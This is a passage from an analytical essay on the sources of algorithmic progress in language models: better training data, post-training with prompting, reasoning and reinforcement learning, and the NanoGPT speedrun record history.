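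The developer also decides how to mix sources, for example 60% English, 30% Chinese and 10% computer code. Many corpora now include synthetic text. About 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus come from web pages that a language model has rephrased. Nvidia had the worst pages rewritten once and the best ones in five styles.

### Why better data counts as algorithmic progress

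The 6ND formula counts tokens without regard to their quality, so a trillion tokens of spam take as much compute as a trillion tokens of textbooks. Analysts credit algorithms with the improvement that compute doesn't explain, which therefore includes any improvement from better text.

How much of the gain from better data the figure includes depends on how performance is measured. The 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues uses loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text. A corpus with many worked mathematics problems could raise a model's test scores considerably but hardly change that loss. Estimates based on loss may therefore include much less of the progress in data than estimates based on test scores.

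### Crossing recipes with corpora

In September 2026, Patel and Han tried to separate the two sources of progress. They chose one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two. The oldest pair was the GPT-2 recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest pair was the recipe for the open model OLMo 2 and Wang and colleagues' corpus, Ultra-FineWeb.

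Patel and Han looked for the best model size for each combination at each of five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They also tuned the learning rate for every recipe except OLMo 2, whose developers had already published suitable values. They kept the tokenizer, batch size and context length the same throughout. Because the models were trained on different text, Patel and Han compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, instead of their losses.

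| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving in compute per year | Saving over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 1.24 times | 3.7 times |
| Newer corpus | 1.51 times | 12.0 times |
| Both together | 1.57 times | About 15 times |

Data therefore saved 3.24 times as much compute as the model recipe did. If the two separate gains are multiplied, data accounts for about 66% of the total on a log scale.

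Patel and Han also trained each of the 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The sum of one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes noise and any interaction between the two. They concluded that the gains are mostly independent, so a better corpus helps an old recipe about as much as it helps a new one.

The figure for both changes together fits this conclusion less well. If the two savings were independent, together they would be about 44-fold, but the measured saving is 15-fold. If both separate gains were measured from the 2019 pair, a developer who has already switched corpora saves a further factor of only 1.25 by switching recipes. One who switches recipes first still saves a factor of about four by switching corpora. Data's share of the joint gain is then between 52% and 92%, depending on which change comes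 first.

One possible reason for the shortfall is that the newest pair had to match the 2019 score with only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A model trained with so little compute may score close to chance on many questions regardless of its training data, which would hide part of the saving.

The results for single years were also erratic. Training on the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources including medical papers, patents and computer code, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material does little to help models answer questions in everyday English. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but worse at the largest.

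### Older and newer web corpora

Patel and Han's result depends on which corpora they chose. In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues ran larger experiments, comparing corpora with 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs of training. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the older web corpora in that study are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while Li and colleagues claim a tenfold gain for their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline.

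The Apple results suggest that the trained classifier accounts for only part of that tenfold gain. Apple's own selection method needed 4.7 times less compute than RefinedWeb and 1.8 times less than DCLM-Baseline. The ratio implies that DCLM-Baseline's additional filtering cut compute by a factor of about 2.6. On text from Nemotron-CC, the same calculation gives 1.9. The rest of the tenfold gain would have to come from earlier steps, such as text extraction and simple rules, or from comparison with a weaker corpus.

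If the older corpora were that similar, progress in data may have come more from a jump when developers began selecting pages with trained classifiers than from steady yearly improvement. A twelvefold gain between a 2019 corpus and a 2025 one is still believable, but a study that ended before the jump would have found a much smaller gain.

### The claim that most progress is data progress

In August 2025, Beren Millidge had already proposed an experiment like Patel and Han's and predicted that data would account for most of the progress. His *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that Qwen3 performs far better than the 2023 model Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He thinks matching Qwen3 by training on Llama 2's kind of text would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

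Millidge thinks people overlook this because nobody releases the models that would reveal it. A model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of text would have been much worse than GPT-4, but no laboratory had a reason to release one. He also points to how much laboratories spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert-written examples and labels, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

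Millidge admits that the essay is based on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. The comparison with Llama 2 also doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, because Qwen3 was trained on far more text. Spending is also weak evidence, since a lab can spend a lot on something that helps only a little.

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho finds the argument strongest for synthetic text and distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho also notes that some estimates of algorithmic progress exclude distilled models and synthetic data by design, and still show very fast progress. He isn't sure the numbers support the argument.

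### Whether fast followers show that data matters most

Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI report that Dwarkesh Patel cites in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A follower can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but those answers don't reveal the model's hyperparameters or architecture. Patel reasons that followers would find it harder to catch up if those hidden details drove most of the progress.

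The argument shows that data is easy to copy, but not that data produced the leader's advantage. Suppose a laboratory invents a better architecture and uses it to train a model that writes excellent code. A rival that trains on that code gets some of the invention's benefit without learning what it was. Anyone looking only at the rival would attribute its improvement to the data and overlook the architecture.

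Methods also spread through publication. Chinese developers published the designs of DeepSeek-V3 and other strong models, and a single paper is enough to explain the Chinchilla sizing rule. Developers could therefore catch up quickly whether progress came from data, published inventions or published findings.

### Whether the gains last at larger scales

Patel and Han's largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than the largest current pretraining runs, which Mohri and colleagues put at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Strict filtering helps small models most, because they have little room for what they learn from poor text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the Apple researchers found that the best percentage of text to keep follows

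share kept = 0.00004 × C^0.25

This gives about 2% at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 4% at 10²⁰ and 22% at 10²³. The formula would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but it can't be trusted that far beyond the experiments. The experiments also started from text that already excluded much of the web's junk. The best share rises much more slowly when developers train a model of fixed size for longer, as most now do.

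Mohri and colleagues studied when filtering stops helping. They trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text as often as was useful. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. With 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually gave the lowest loss. Models of that size even benefited from adding pages with their words in random order, perhaps because a page that mentions both France and Paris still links the two.

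Larger samples needed more training before the unfiltered text gave better results. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to all 240 trillion tokens and predict that unfiltered text will outperform RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. The largest current runs use about 2,000 times less compute, so simple filters should still save compute for now.

A shortage of good text limits strict filtering much sooner. The full DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, but a trillion-parameter model needs about 20 trillion under the Chinchilla rule, and Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion. Repeating the text helps only up to a point. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) addressed the shortage by relaxing the filters, combining several classifiers and adding rephrased text. Models trained on its full corpus matched those trained on DCLM-Baseline on MMLU, and the corpus had four times as many distinct tokens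 of real text.

In a comparison that Wang and colleagues cite, the better of two corpora depended on the length of training. After 8 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered corpus, scored higher on a test of common sense than one trained on ordinary FineWeb. After 380 billion tokens, the FineWeb model scored higher on that test and several others.

Patel and Han's experiment probably exaggerates how much strict filtering helps large models, but it also leaves out the benefit of newer corpora being larger. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs fewer than 6 billion tokens by the Chinchilla rule, so even OpenWebText was large enough. A modern laboratory with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it thousands of times. The 3.24-to-1 ratio might also rise or fall at the frontier, because some inventions help large models more than small ones.

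### Text that resembles the tests

Developers choose training text by testing models trained on it, so their corpora gradually come to suit the tests. The Apple researchers did this deliberately. They ranked web pages by similarity to the practice questions of ten common benchmarks and kept the top tenth. Training on these pages instead of DCLM-Baseline cut the compute needed to reach a given average score on those benchmarks by a factor of 2.1.

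The benefit varied greatly between tests. Compared with unfiltered text, the saving was 10.4 times on easy science questions but only 1.8 times on Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Choosing text for a single test had even clearer effects. A model trained on text resembling trivia questions answered 48.8% of the trivia questions correctly, while one trained on text resembling science questions answered 25.7%. On the science questions, the second model scored 81.1% and the first 76.6%.

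The model trained for the ten common tests scored 66.5% on them, ahead of DCLM-Baseline's 64.8%, but on 39 other benchmarks it averaged 44.2%, behind DCLM-Baseline's 46.3%. Without the 39 other benchmarks, the new corpus would have looked better in general.

This is a serious problem for the twelvefold figure. Wang and colleagues chose the examples for Ultra-FineWeb's classifier partly by whether they raised test scores, while OpenWebText was selected using Reddit votes. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from data that more closely matches multiple-choice questions. Millidge readily accepts this, and compares modern models to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. He expects Llama 2 to know more than these models about obscure forum posts from 2008, but doubts that anyone cares.

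But choosing text to suit a wide range of tasks evidently also helps with tasks it wasn't chosen for. When the Apple researchers selected text to suit the 39 other benchmarks, the model scored 65.0% on the ten common ones, compared with 63.3% for unfiltered text.

### What the data gains imply for the thesis

Patel and Han gave every recipe a suitable learning rate and the best model size, so the GPT-2 recipe already benefited from most of what researchers later learned about sizing and tuning. The 3.7-fold gain therefore comes mostly from inventions such as new optimisers, position encodings and activation functions. On the narrow reading, data is a separate cause and the largest one, inventions come second, and the experiment can't show how much findings about the training algorithm contributed.

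On the broad reading, the twelvefold gain counts as findings, because the old recipe could have produced it with different text. Findings would then account for about two thirds of the progress from 2019 to 2025, at this scale and on these tests. This is the best experimental support for the thesis, but it depends on starting the comparison after the transformer. Adding the twelvefold gain to Gundlach's reconstruction, which starts with LSTMs, raises the share of findings from 16% to about 36%, and inventions still account for most of the total. The 36% is a rough estimate because it combines savings measured by loss with savings measured by test scores.

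Synthetic text is harder to assign to either side. A model's ability to rephrase pages well comes from earlier inventions and a lot of compute, so its text carries gains from both. But Patel and Han did not study synthetic text, and most of their corpora are selections from the same web archive. Their twelvefold gain comes largely from choosing better among existing pages. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly treats past improvements in data as ways of extracting skill and knowledge that people already had.

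## Better use of trained models: prompting, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

Developers can still improve a model a lot after pretraining. Changing the prompt or letting the model write for longer before it answers can produce better answers without changing any weights. Further training can change which answers it tends to give. The experiments on recipes and corpora stopped at the end of pretraining, so they measured none of these gains.

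### Examples and worked reasoning in the prompt

In-context learning means that a trained model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3, with no training beyond pretraining, often answered a question better if the prompt began with a few solved questions of the same kind. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google added written reasoning to such examples. The models then wrote out their own reasoning, which the researchers called a chain of thought, before answering.

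Suppose a model is asked how many books a library has left if it starts with 23 boxes of 12 books and lends out 57. If the examples in the prompt give only answers, the model has to produce 219 straight after reading the question. If the examples include the working, the model first writes that 23 × 12 = 276 and then that 276 − 57 = 219. A network does about the same amount of calculation for every token, so 30 tokens of working give it about 30 times as much calculation before it answers. It can also refer back to the 276, which is now part of the text.

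Prompting with examples and chain-of-thought prompting count as findings only on the broad reading, because they change only the prompt. Their benefits also depend on scale, as the transformer's advantage does. Small models gained little from examples, and chain of thought usually helped large models more than small ones.

### Early estimates of the savings

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts published results for such techniques into compute-equivalent gains. The models it covers are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. For chain of thought, it compares two versions of Google's PaLM trained on the same amount of text, one with 62 billion parameters and one with 540 billion. On school mathematics problems, chain of thought raised the smaller model's score by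 more than switching to the larger model did. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was about nine.

| Technique | Saving in training compute | Extra training | Cost per answer | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26 times | None | 5 to 50 times | Finding (broad reading) |
| Chain of thought | About 9 times on some mathematics tests | None | Up to 10 times | Finding (broad reading) |
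| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 times in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged | Finding (broad reading) |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | 1 to more than 20 times | 0.1% | Unchanged | Invention |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 times in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times | Invention |

Most of the techniques saved more than a factor of five in training compute, and the extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original run. But each figure applies only to the tests used to measure it. For example, the model with tools had access to a translator but didn't translate noticeably better. The gains from chain-of-thought were also smaller when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models.

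Badly sized models inflate some of the figures too. The compute saving of more than 26 times from putting solved examples in the prompt comes from a comparison with the largest GPT-3. By the original Chinchilla formula, a well-sized model would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 2.4 times less compute, so the saving compared with that model would be more than 11 times.

### What reasoning models gained and what they cost to run

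In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained further, partly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their scores. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the curve implied that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1.

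Other tests, and a similar comparison between two Claude models, gave estimates of 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The additional training probably increased total training compute by less than 20%. Ho and Berg suggest that, on these tests, the gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's. That is hard to reconcile with Gundlach's estimates, which put the transformer's advantage at 77 times by 2017, though they are based on loss rather than test scores.

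Longer reasoning saves training compute but requires much more compute when the model is used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Under the Chinchilla rule, pretraining with ten times as much compute would produce a model only about 3.2 times as large, which would use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. A developer who expects heavy use could therefore save compute overall by training the larger model instead, if enough text were available.

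With extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept about half of the gain on a log scale. A tenfold gain would then be roughly a factor of three from the additional training and another factor of three from longer answers. This split is uncertain because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The tenfold total could also be too low, because the models used to fit the curve had been improving for other reasons, which makes extra compute look more effective than it was.

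The benefit was broad but uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were much better at mathematics but only a little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers, so they probably overstate the gain on other kinds of work.

### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

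Reinforcement learning on checkable answers repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program checks each one, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code, and gives it a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The optimiser makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In a simple version, each answer changes a weight w by

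η × (r − b) × (rate at which ln p rises with w)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the whole answer, including its chain of thought, and b is the average reward of the group. If two of the eight answers are right, b is 0.25. The update then pushes the right answers up with a strength of 0.75 and the wrong ones down with a strength of 0.25. If all eight are wrong, r − b is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gets at least one right answer in only 0.8% of such groups.

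Most of this is old. Ronald Williams published the basic rule in 1992. A 2017 method called PPO added a limit on how far one update can move the probabilities, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. InstructGPT's rewards came from another network that predicted which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek's GRPO, from 2024, uses the group average as b, so it doesn't need a separate network to estimate b. The newer parts are automatic checkers for large numbers of problems, very long chains of thought and much more compute. OpenAI describes its o-series models only in general terms, as the product of "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". Reasoning training typically also includes fine-tuning on worked examples, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*.

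The method is close to ordinary training. If b is zero in the formula, wrong answers have no effect, and the update is exactly next-token training on the model's own right answers. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues used a similar procedure, called STaR. They had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that led to right answers and fine-tuned the model on them. Any gain that this simpler procedure could produce is a data improvement, and therefore a finding on the broad reading. Only the additional benefit from making wrong answers less likely, or from limiting the size of updates, needs a new update rule.

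### Whether the training creates abilities or draws them out

Reinforcement learning may improve a model's performance by giving it a new ability or by making it use an old one more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a trained model solves problems that its base model can't solve in hundreds of attempts, the training has probably added a new ability.

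An invented example with two problems shows how the comparison can reverse.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model does far better on a first attempt. But it has lost the small chance it had of solving problem B, so the base model does better when both get 256 attempts.

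Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models always did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

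The team also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. For each, it measured how far the trained model's first-attempt score fell short of the base model's score with 256 attempts. On new problems of the same kind, the gap ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points. The choice of algorithm made very little difference, at least at this scale, which is evidence against crediting the newer variants with much of the gain.

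A base model given many attempts might reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check this, the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Results were similar for programming problems, which are harder to solve by luck because the code has to pass a series of tests.

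The team's other evidence is weaker. The team found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, and concluded that the base model could easily have written them. But perplexity is averaged per token, so a wordier answer can score well even if the base model would rarely take that approach. The test also covered only two problems.

Several groups have disputed the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that pass@k should count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. They used a language model to judge the reasoning and found that the trained model stayed ahead even after many attempts. This conflicts with what Yue found by reading individual solutions, a check that covered few problems but did not depend on another model's judgement.

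Longer training can also change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on a varied set of problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, the trained model lost its advantage when both models were allowed many attempts, as in Yue's experiments. Both results could therefore be right. Mathematics dominates the training of many base models, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add.

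The order of the problems may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the difficulty of the training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is plausible because a model that never solves a hard problem learns nothing from it, but practice on easier problems may raise its success rate enough for it to get an occasional reward. Mohammad Hossein Amani and colleagues get a similar effect by showing the model the beginning of a worked solution and revealing less of it as the model improves. Both methods change the training problems, so a resulting gain would be a finding about ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the ability were new to the model.

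The distinction between new and old abilities also becomes less useful on long tasks. Suppose a programming task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will finish without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, it will do so 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it could not have completed the task reliably in any realistic number of attempts. Yue's experiments used single questions, and the paper suggests that training with many rounds of interaction might produce different results.

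The dispute remained open in late 2026. Pachocki wrote that most other methods are "*harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which is close to Yue's view. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 0.76. The training text couldn't have contained the solutions to those problems, so current systems do more than repeat known answers. But both pretraining and post-training had changed by then, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

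### GPT-4o and o3

By OpenAI's published figures, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores on tests of capability. The table combines figures from Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises, with Epoch AI's public index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Epoch's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
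| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

The two indices agree closely. On Epoch's index, o3 scores about 18 points higher than the first version of GPT-4o, which was released eleven months earlier. Epoch AI found that the best scores among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year, so at that rate the same gain would take about three years. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than o3 did but scored 10 to 12 points lower.

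*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but o3's scores also include the benefit of writing far more tokens before answering, so comparing it with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI may also have built o3 on GPT-4.1, which Epoch AI scores at 137. In that case, reasoning training and longer reasoning would account for only about half of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The rest would come from whatever improved GPT-4.1 over GPT-4o without lowering the loss much.

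Training on similar problems can explain part of some gains. François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), reported results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he designed to test adaptation to new tasks. GPT-4o had scored 5% and an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, but o3's training had included the public puzzles. With 172 times as much compute, o3 scored 87.5%.

Claude models also became more capable with little change in loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

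### How the gains grow with more compute

AI labs soon put more of their compute into post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues looked for a scaling law for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They described a model's success rate after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

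score = R + (A − R)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model reaches 40% at M, 56% at ten times M and 59.6% at a hundred times M. Most of the benefit of one training recipe can therefore come within a limited range of compute, after which a developer needs to raise the ceiling.

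How a recipe averages losses, rescales rewards and orders problems mainly affected how quickly models approached the performance ceiling. Larger batches, longer answers and higher numerical precision in the final layer could raise the ceiling itself. These are mostly settings of an existing method, so the experiments give some support to the thesis within reinforcement learning. But they measured success on problems like those in training, so they don't show how far the gains extend to other tasks.

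Each answer also provides very little feedback. Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that this makes reinforcement learning a very inefficient way to train. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, even if the answer took 10,000 tokens to write. At a loss of 0.9, close to GPT-4o's, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text carry about 13,000 bits. These figures exaggerate the difference in useful feedback, because most of the bits in text concern details that nobody needs, whereas the mark concerns exactly the skill that the developer wants. A developer can also reuse successful answers to train other models. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on a stronger model's answers solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given.

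So far, progress hasn't obviously slowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at those tasks and no outside tools, conditions developers had not focused on. Longer reasoning and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived within a few months of each other, so we can't tell from the trend which mattered more.

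### Sorting the gains

On the broad reading, solved examples, chain-of-thought prompts and longer answers from an unchanged model all count as findings about existing methods, as does fine-tuning on better examples. Tools, text retrieval and separate models that choose between answers are inventions relative to a plain language model.

Whether reinforcement learning counts as an invention or a finding about existing methods depends on the baseline. It is an invention relative to a recipe that stops after pretraining, because it introduces a different update rule. But InstructGPT already used PPO, and much of what has changed since then is the problems, the source of the rewards, the length of the answers and the amount of compute. A defender of the thesis can reasonably call most of that a finding, although researchers still had to build the answer checkers and make very long training runs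 stable.

Yue's results strengthen this case for some problems. A base model that solves a problem 10% of the time needs about 15 attempts for an 80% chance of success. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 80%, the unchanged model could already have matched that with 15 attempts, provided a checker could recognise the right answer. Where no checker exists at the time of use, training provides a success rate that the base model alone did not.

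To settle the question, a laboratory would have to start with one base model and compare careful prompting, repeated attempts, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and full reinforcement learning, using the same compute for each answer. No leading laboratory has published such a comparison for its largest models.

The overall split depends heavily on whether the tenfold gain from reasoning models counts as an invention or a finding. When this gain is added to Gundlach's reconstruction and the twelvefold gain from data, findings account for 29% of the total on a log scale if it is an invention, and 47% if it is a finding. Counting only the half that comes from longer answers as a finding gives 38%. All three shares are rough estimates.

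## What repeated search on one training problem finds

The shares of progress calculated so far combine studies that used different models, texts and measures. The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that METR and Gundlach have studied, avoids most of these differences. Contestants try to train a small language model to the same loss, on the same text and the same kind of machine, faster than anyone before. The code for each record is public, so the contest comes close to a controlled history of algorithmic progress.

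### The rules and the record

The contest grew out of Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. In May 2024 his code took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. At that loss, the model assigns the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%. According to the contest's project page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants may change the architecture, the optimiser, the settings and the code, but not the stream of training tokens. They must also submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

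The text is fixed, so nearly all the findings in this contest concern the training algorithm. The contest therefore tests the narrow reading of the thesis. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a better tokenizer, but the rules did not allow the entry.

Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) describes the newest record, from late October, which cut training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. That is about 400 times faster than in May 2024. The table shows some of the steps.

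| Record | Change | Time before | Time after | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate; rotary encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min | Finding and invention |
| 3 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | Invention |
| 6 | Muon's extra work divided among the chips | 15.2 min | 13.1 min | Implementation gain |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | Implementation gain |
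| 12 | Much longer sequences, using the FlexAttention library | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | Finding and implementation gain |
| 13 | Attention window that widens during training | 5.03 min | 4.66 min | Finding |
| 14 | Value embeddings (extra token vectors fed into attention) | 4.66 min | 4.41 min | Invention |
| 18 | Tighter cap on the output scores | 3.57 min | 3.40 min | Finding |
| October 2026 | N-gram hints | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | Invention |

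Brunborg's method retrieves information about n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, and gives it to the network as a hint. N-gram statistics are among the oldest tools in language modelling, but an ordinary transformer has no such retrieval step.

### Adding up the log

The logarithm of each reduction in time measures its share of the progress, as it did for savings in compute. The project page lists 40 improvements up to record 41, in October 2025. Together they made training 19.7 times faster, after correcting for new timing rules that added a few seconds to record 21. Many records combine several changes, so the last column of the next table divides each such record's gain equally among the changes in its description.

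| Type of gain | Records of this type alone | Combined speed-up | Share of the logarithm | Share after dividing mixed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 6 | 1.38 times | 11% | 39% |
| Findings | 7 | 1.20 times | 6% | 34% |
| Implementation gains | 10 | 1.43 times | 12% | 27% |
| Mixed or unclear | 17 | 8.3 times | 71% | |

No type of gain has a majority. The division is rough because the changes in a record may not have helped equally. Record 5 cut the time by 32% with a new activation function, QK norm, zero initial weights in some layers and a padded token table, and its entry doesn't list their separate effects. Record 8 gave the output layer its own weights, which it had previously shared with the token vectors. Many training programs offer this as an option, so it appears in the table as a finding. Counting it as an invention would change the shares to 42% for inventions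 and 31% for findings.

Better figures exist for about three months in mid-2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the seconds that each change saved, 28 in total. By the definitions used here, findings such as different batch sizes for different parameters saved 12.5 seconds, implementation gains 10.5 and inventions 5. A changing attention window, which saved 4 seconds, is the hardest entry to place because it relies on YaRN, a formula that rescales the position encoding as the window grows. If the whole entry is moved from findings to inventions, inventions come slightly ahead, at 9 seconds against 8.5.

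Adding the newest record's n-gram hints to the 40 sorted improvements raises the share of inventions from 39% to 62% and lowers the share of findings to 22%. These figures leave out the 3.5-fold gain between October 2025 and the 39.9-second record. A single entry can therefore decide the result, as the transformer did in Gundlach's reconstruction.

METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where each idea came from. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted 3.0 times, and ideas they invented themselves 1.6 times. On a log scale, original ideas produced about 14% of the gain. This is lower than the 39% above because METR asked whether an idea was new to the world. Rotary encoding, for instance, is an import by METR's test, even though it is a computation that the 2024 baseline didn't contain. The contest's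 early progress came mostly from catching up with inventions that others had already published.

Estimates of the implementation gains also differ. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI systems to estimate each record's training FLOPs and concluded that gains other than saved operations contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup. But the ten records that changed only the implementation together gave a 1.43-fold speedup. The two figures could both be right if other changes made the chips less efficient, for example by adding many small operations that leave them waiting for data. The token counts are less ambiguous. By October 2025 the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the baseline. The recorded time fell by a factor of 19.2, which combines a factor of 13.7 from learning more per token and a factor of 1.4 from processing tokens faster.

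### Whether the returns diminish

The average record now saves far less than it did at the start.

| Records | Average reduction in time per record |
|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | 18% |
| 13 to 21 | 5.8% |
| 22 to 41 | 1.2% |
| 42 to 77 | 1.4% |

Returns to labour in the NanoGPT speedrun stopped declining in early 2025. Early gains cost about $200 in labour for each 1% improvement, and METR estimates that the cost was $2,500 from record 19 onwards. This higher figure stayed roughly level while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR finds this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. According to a comment on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, some observers thought the contest had run its course after the first eight months, when training was already 15 times faster.

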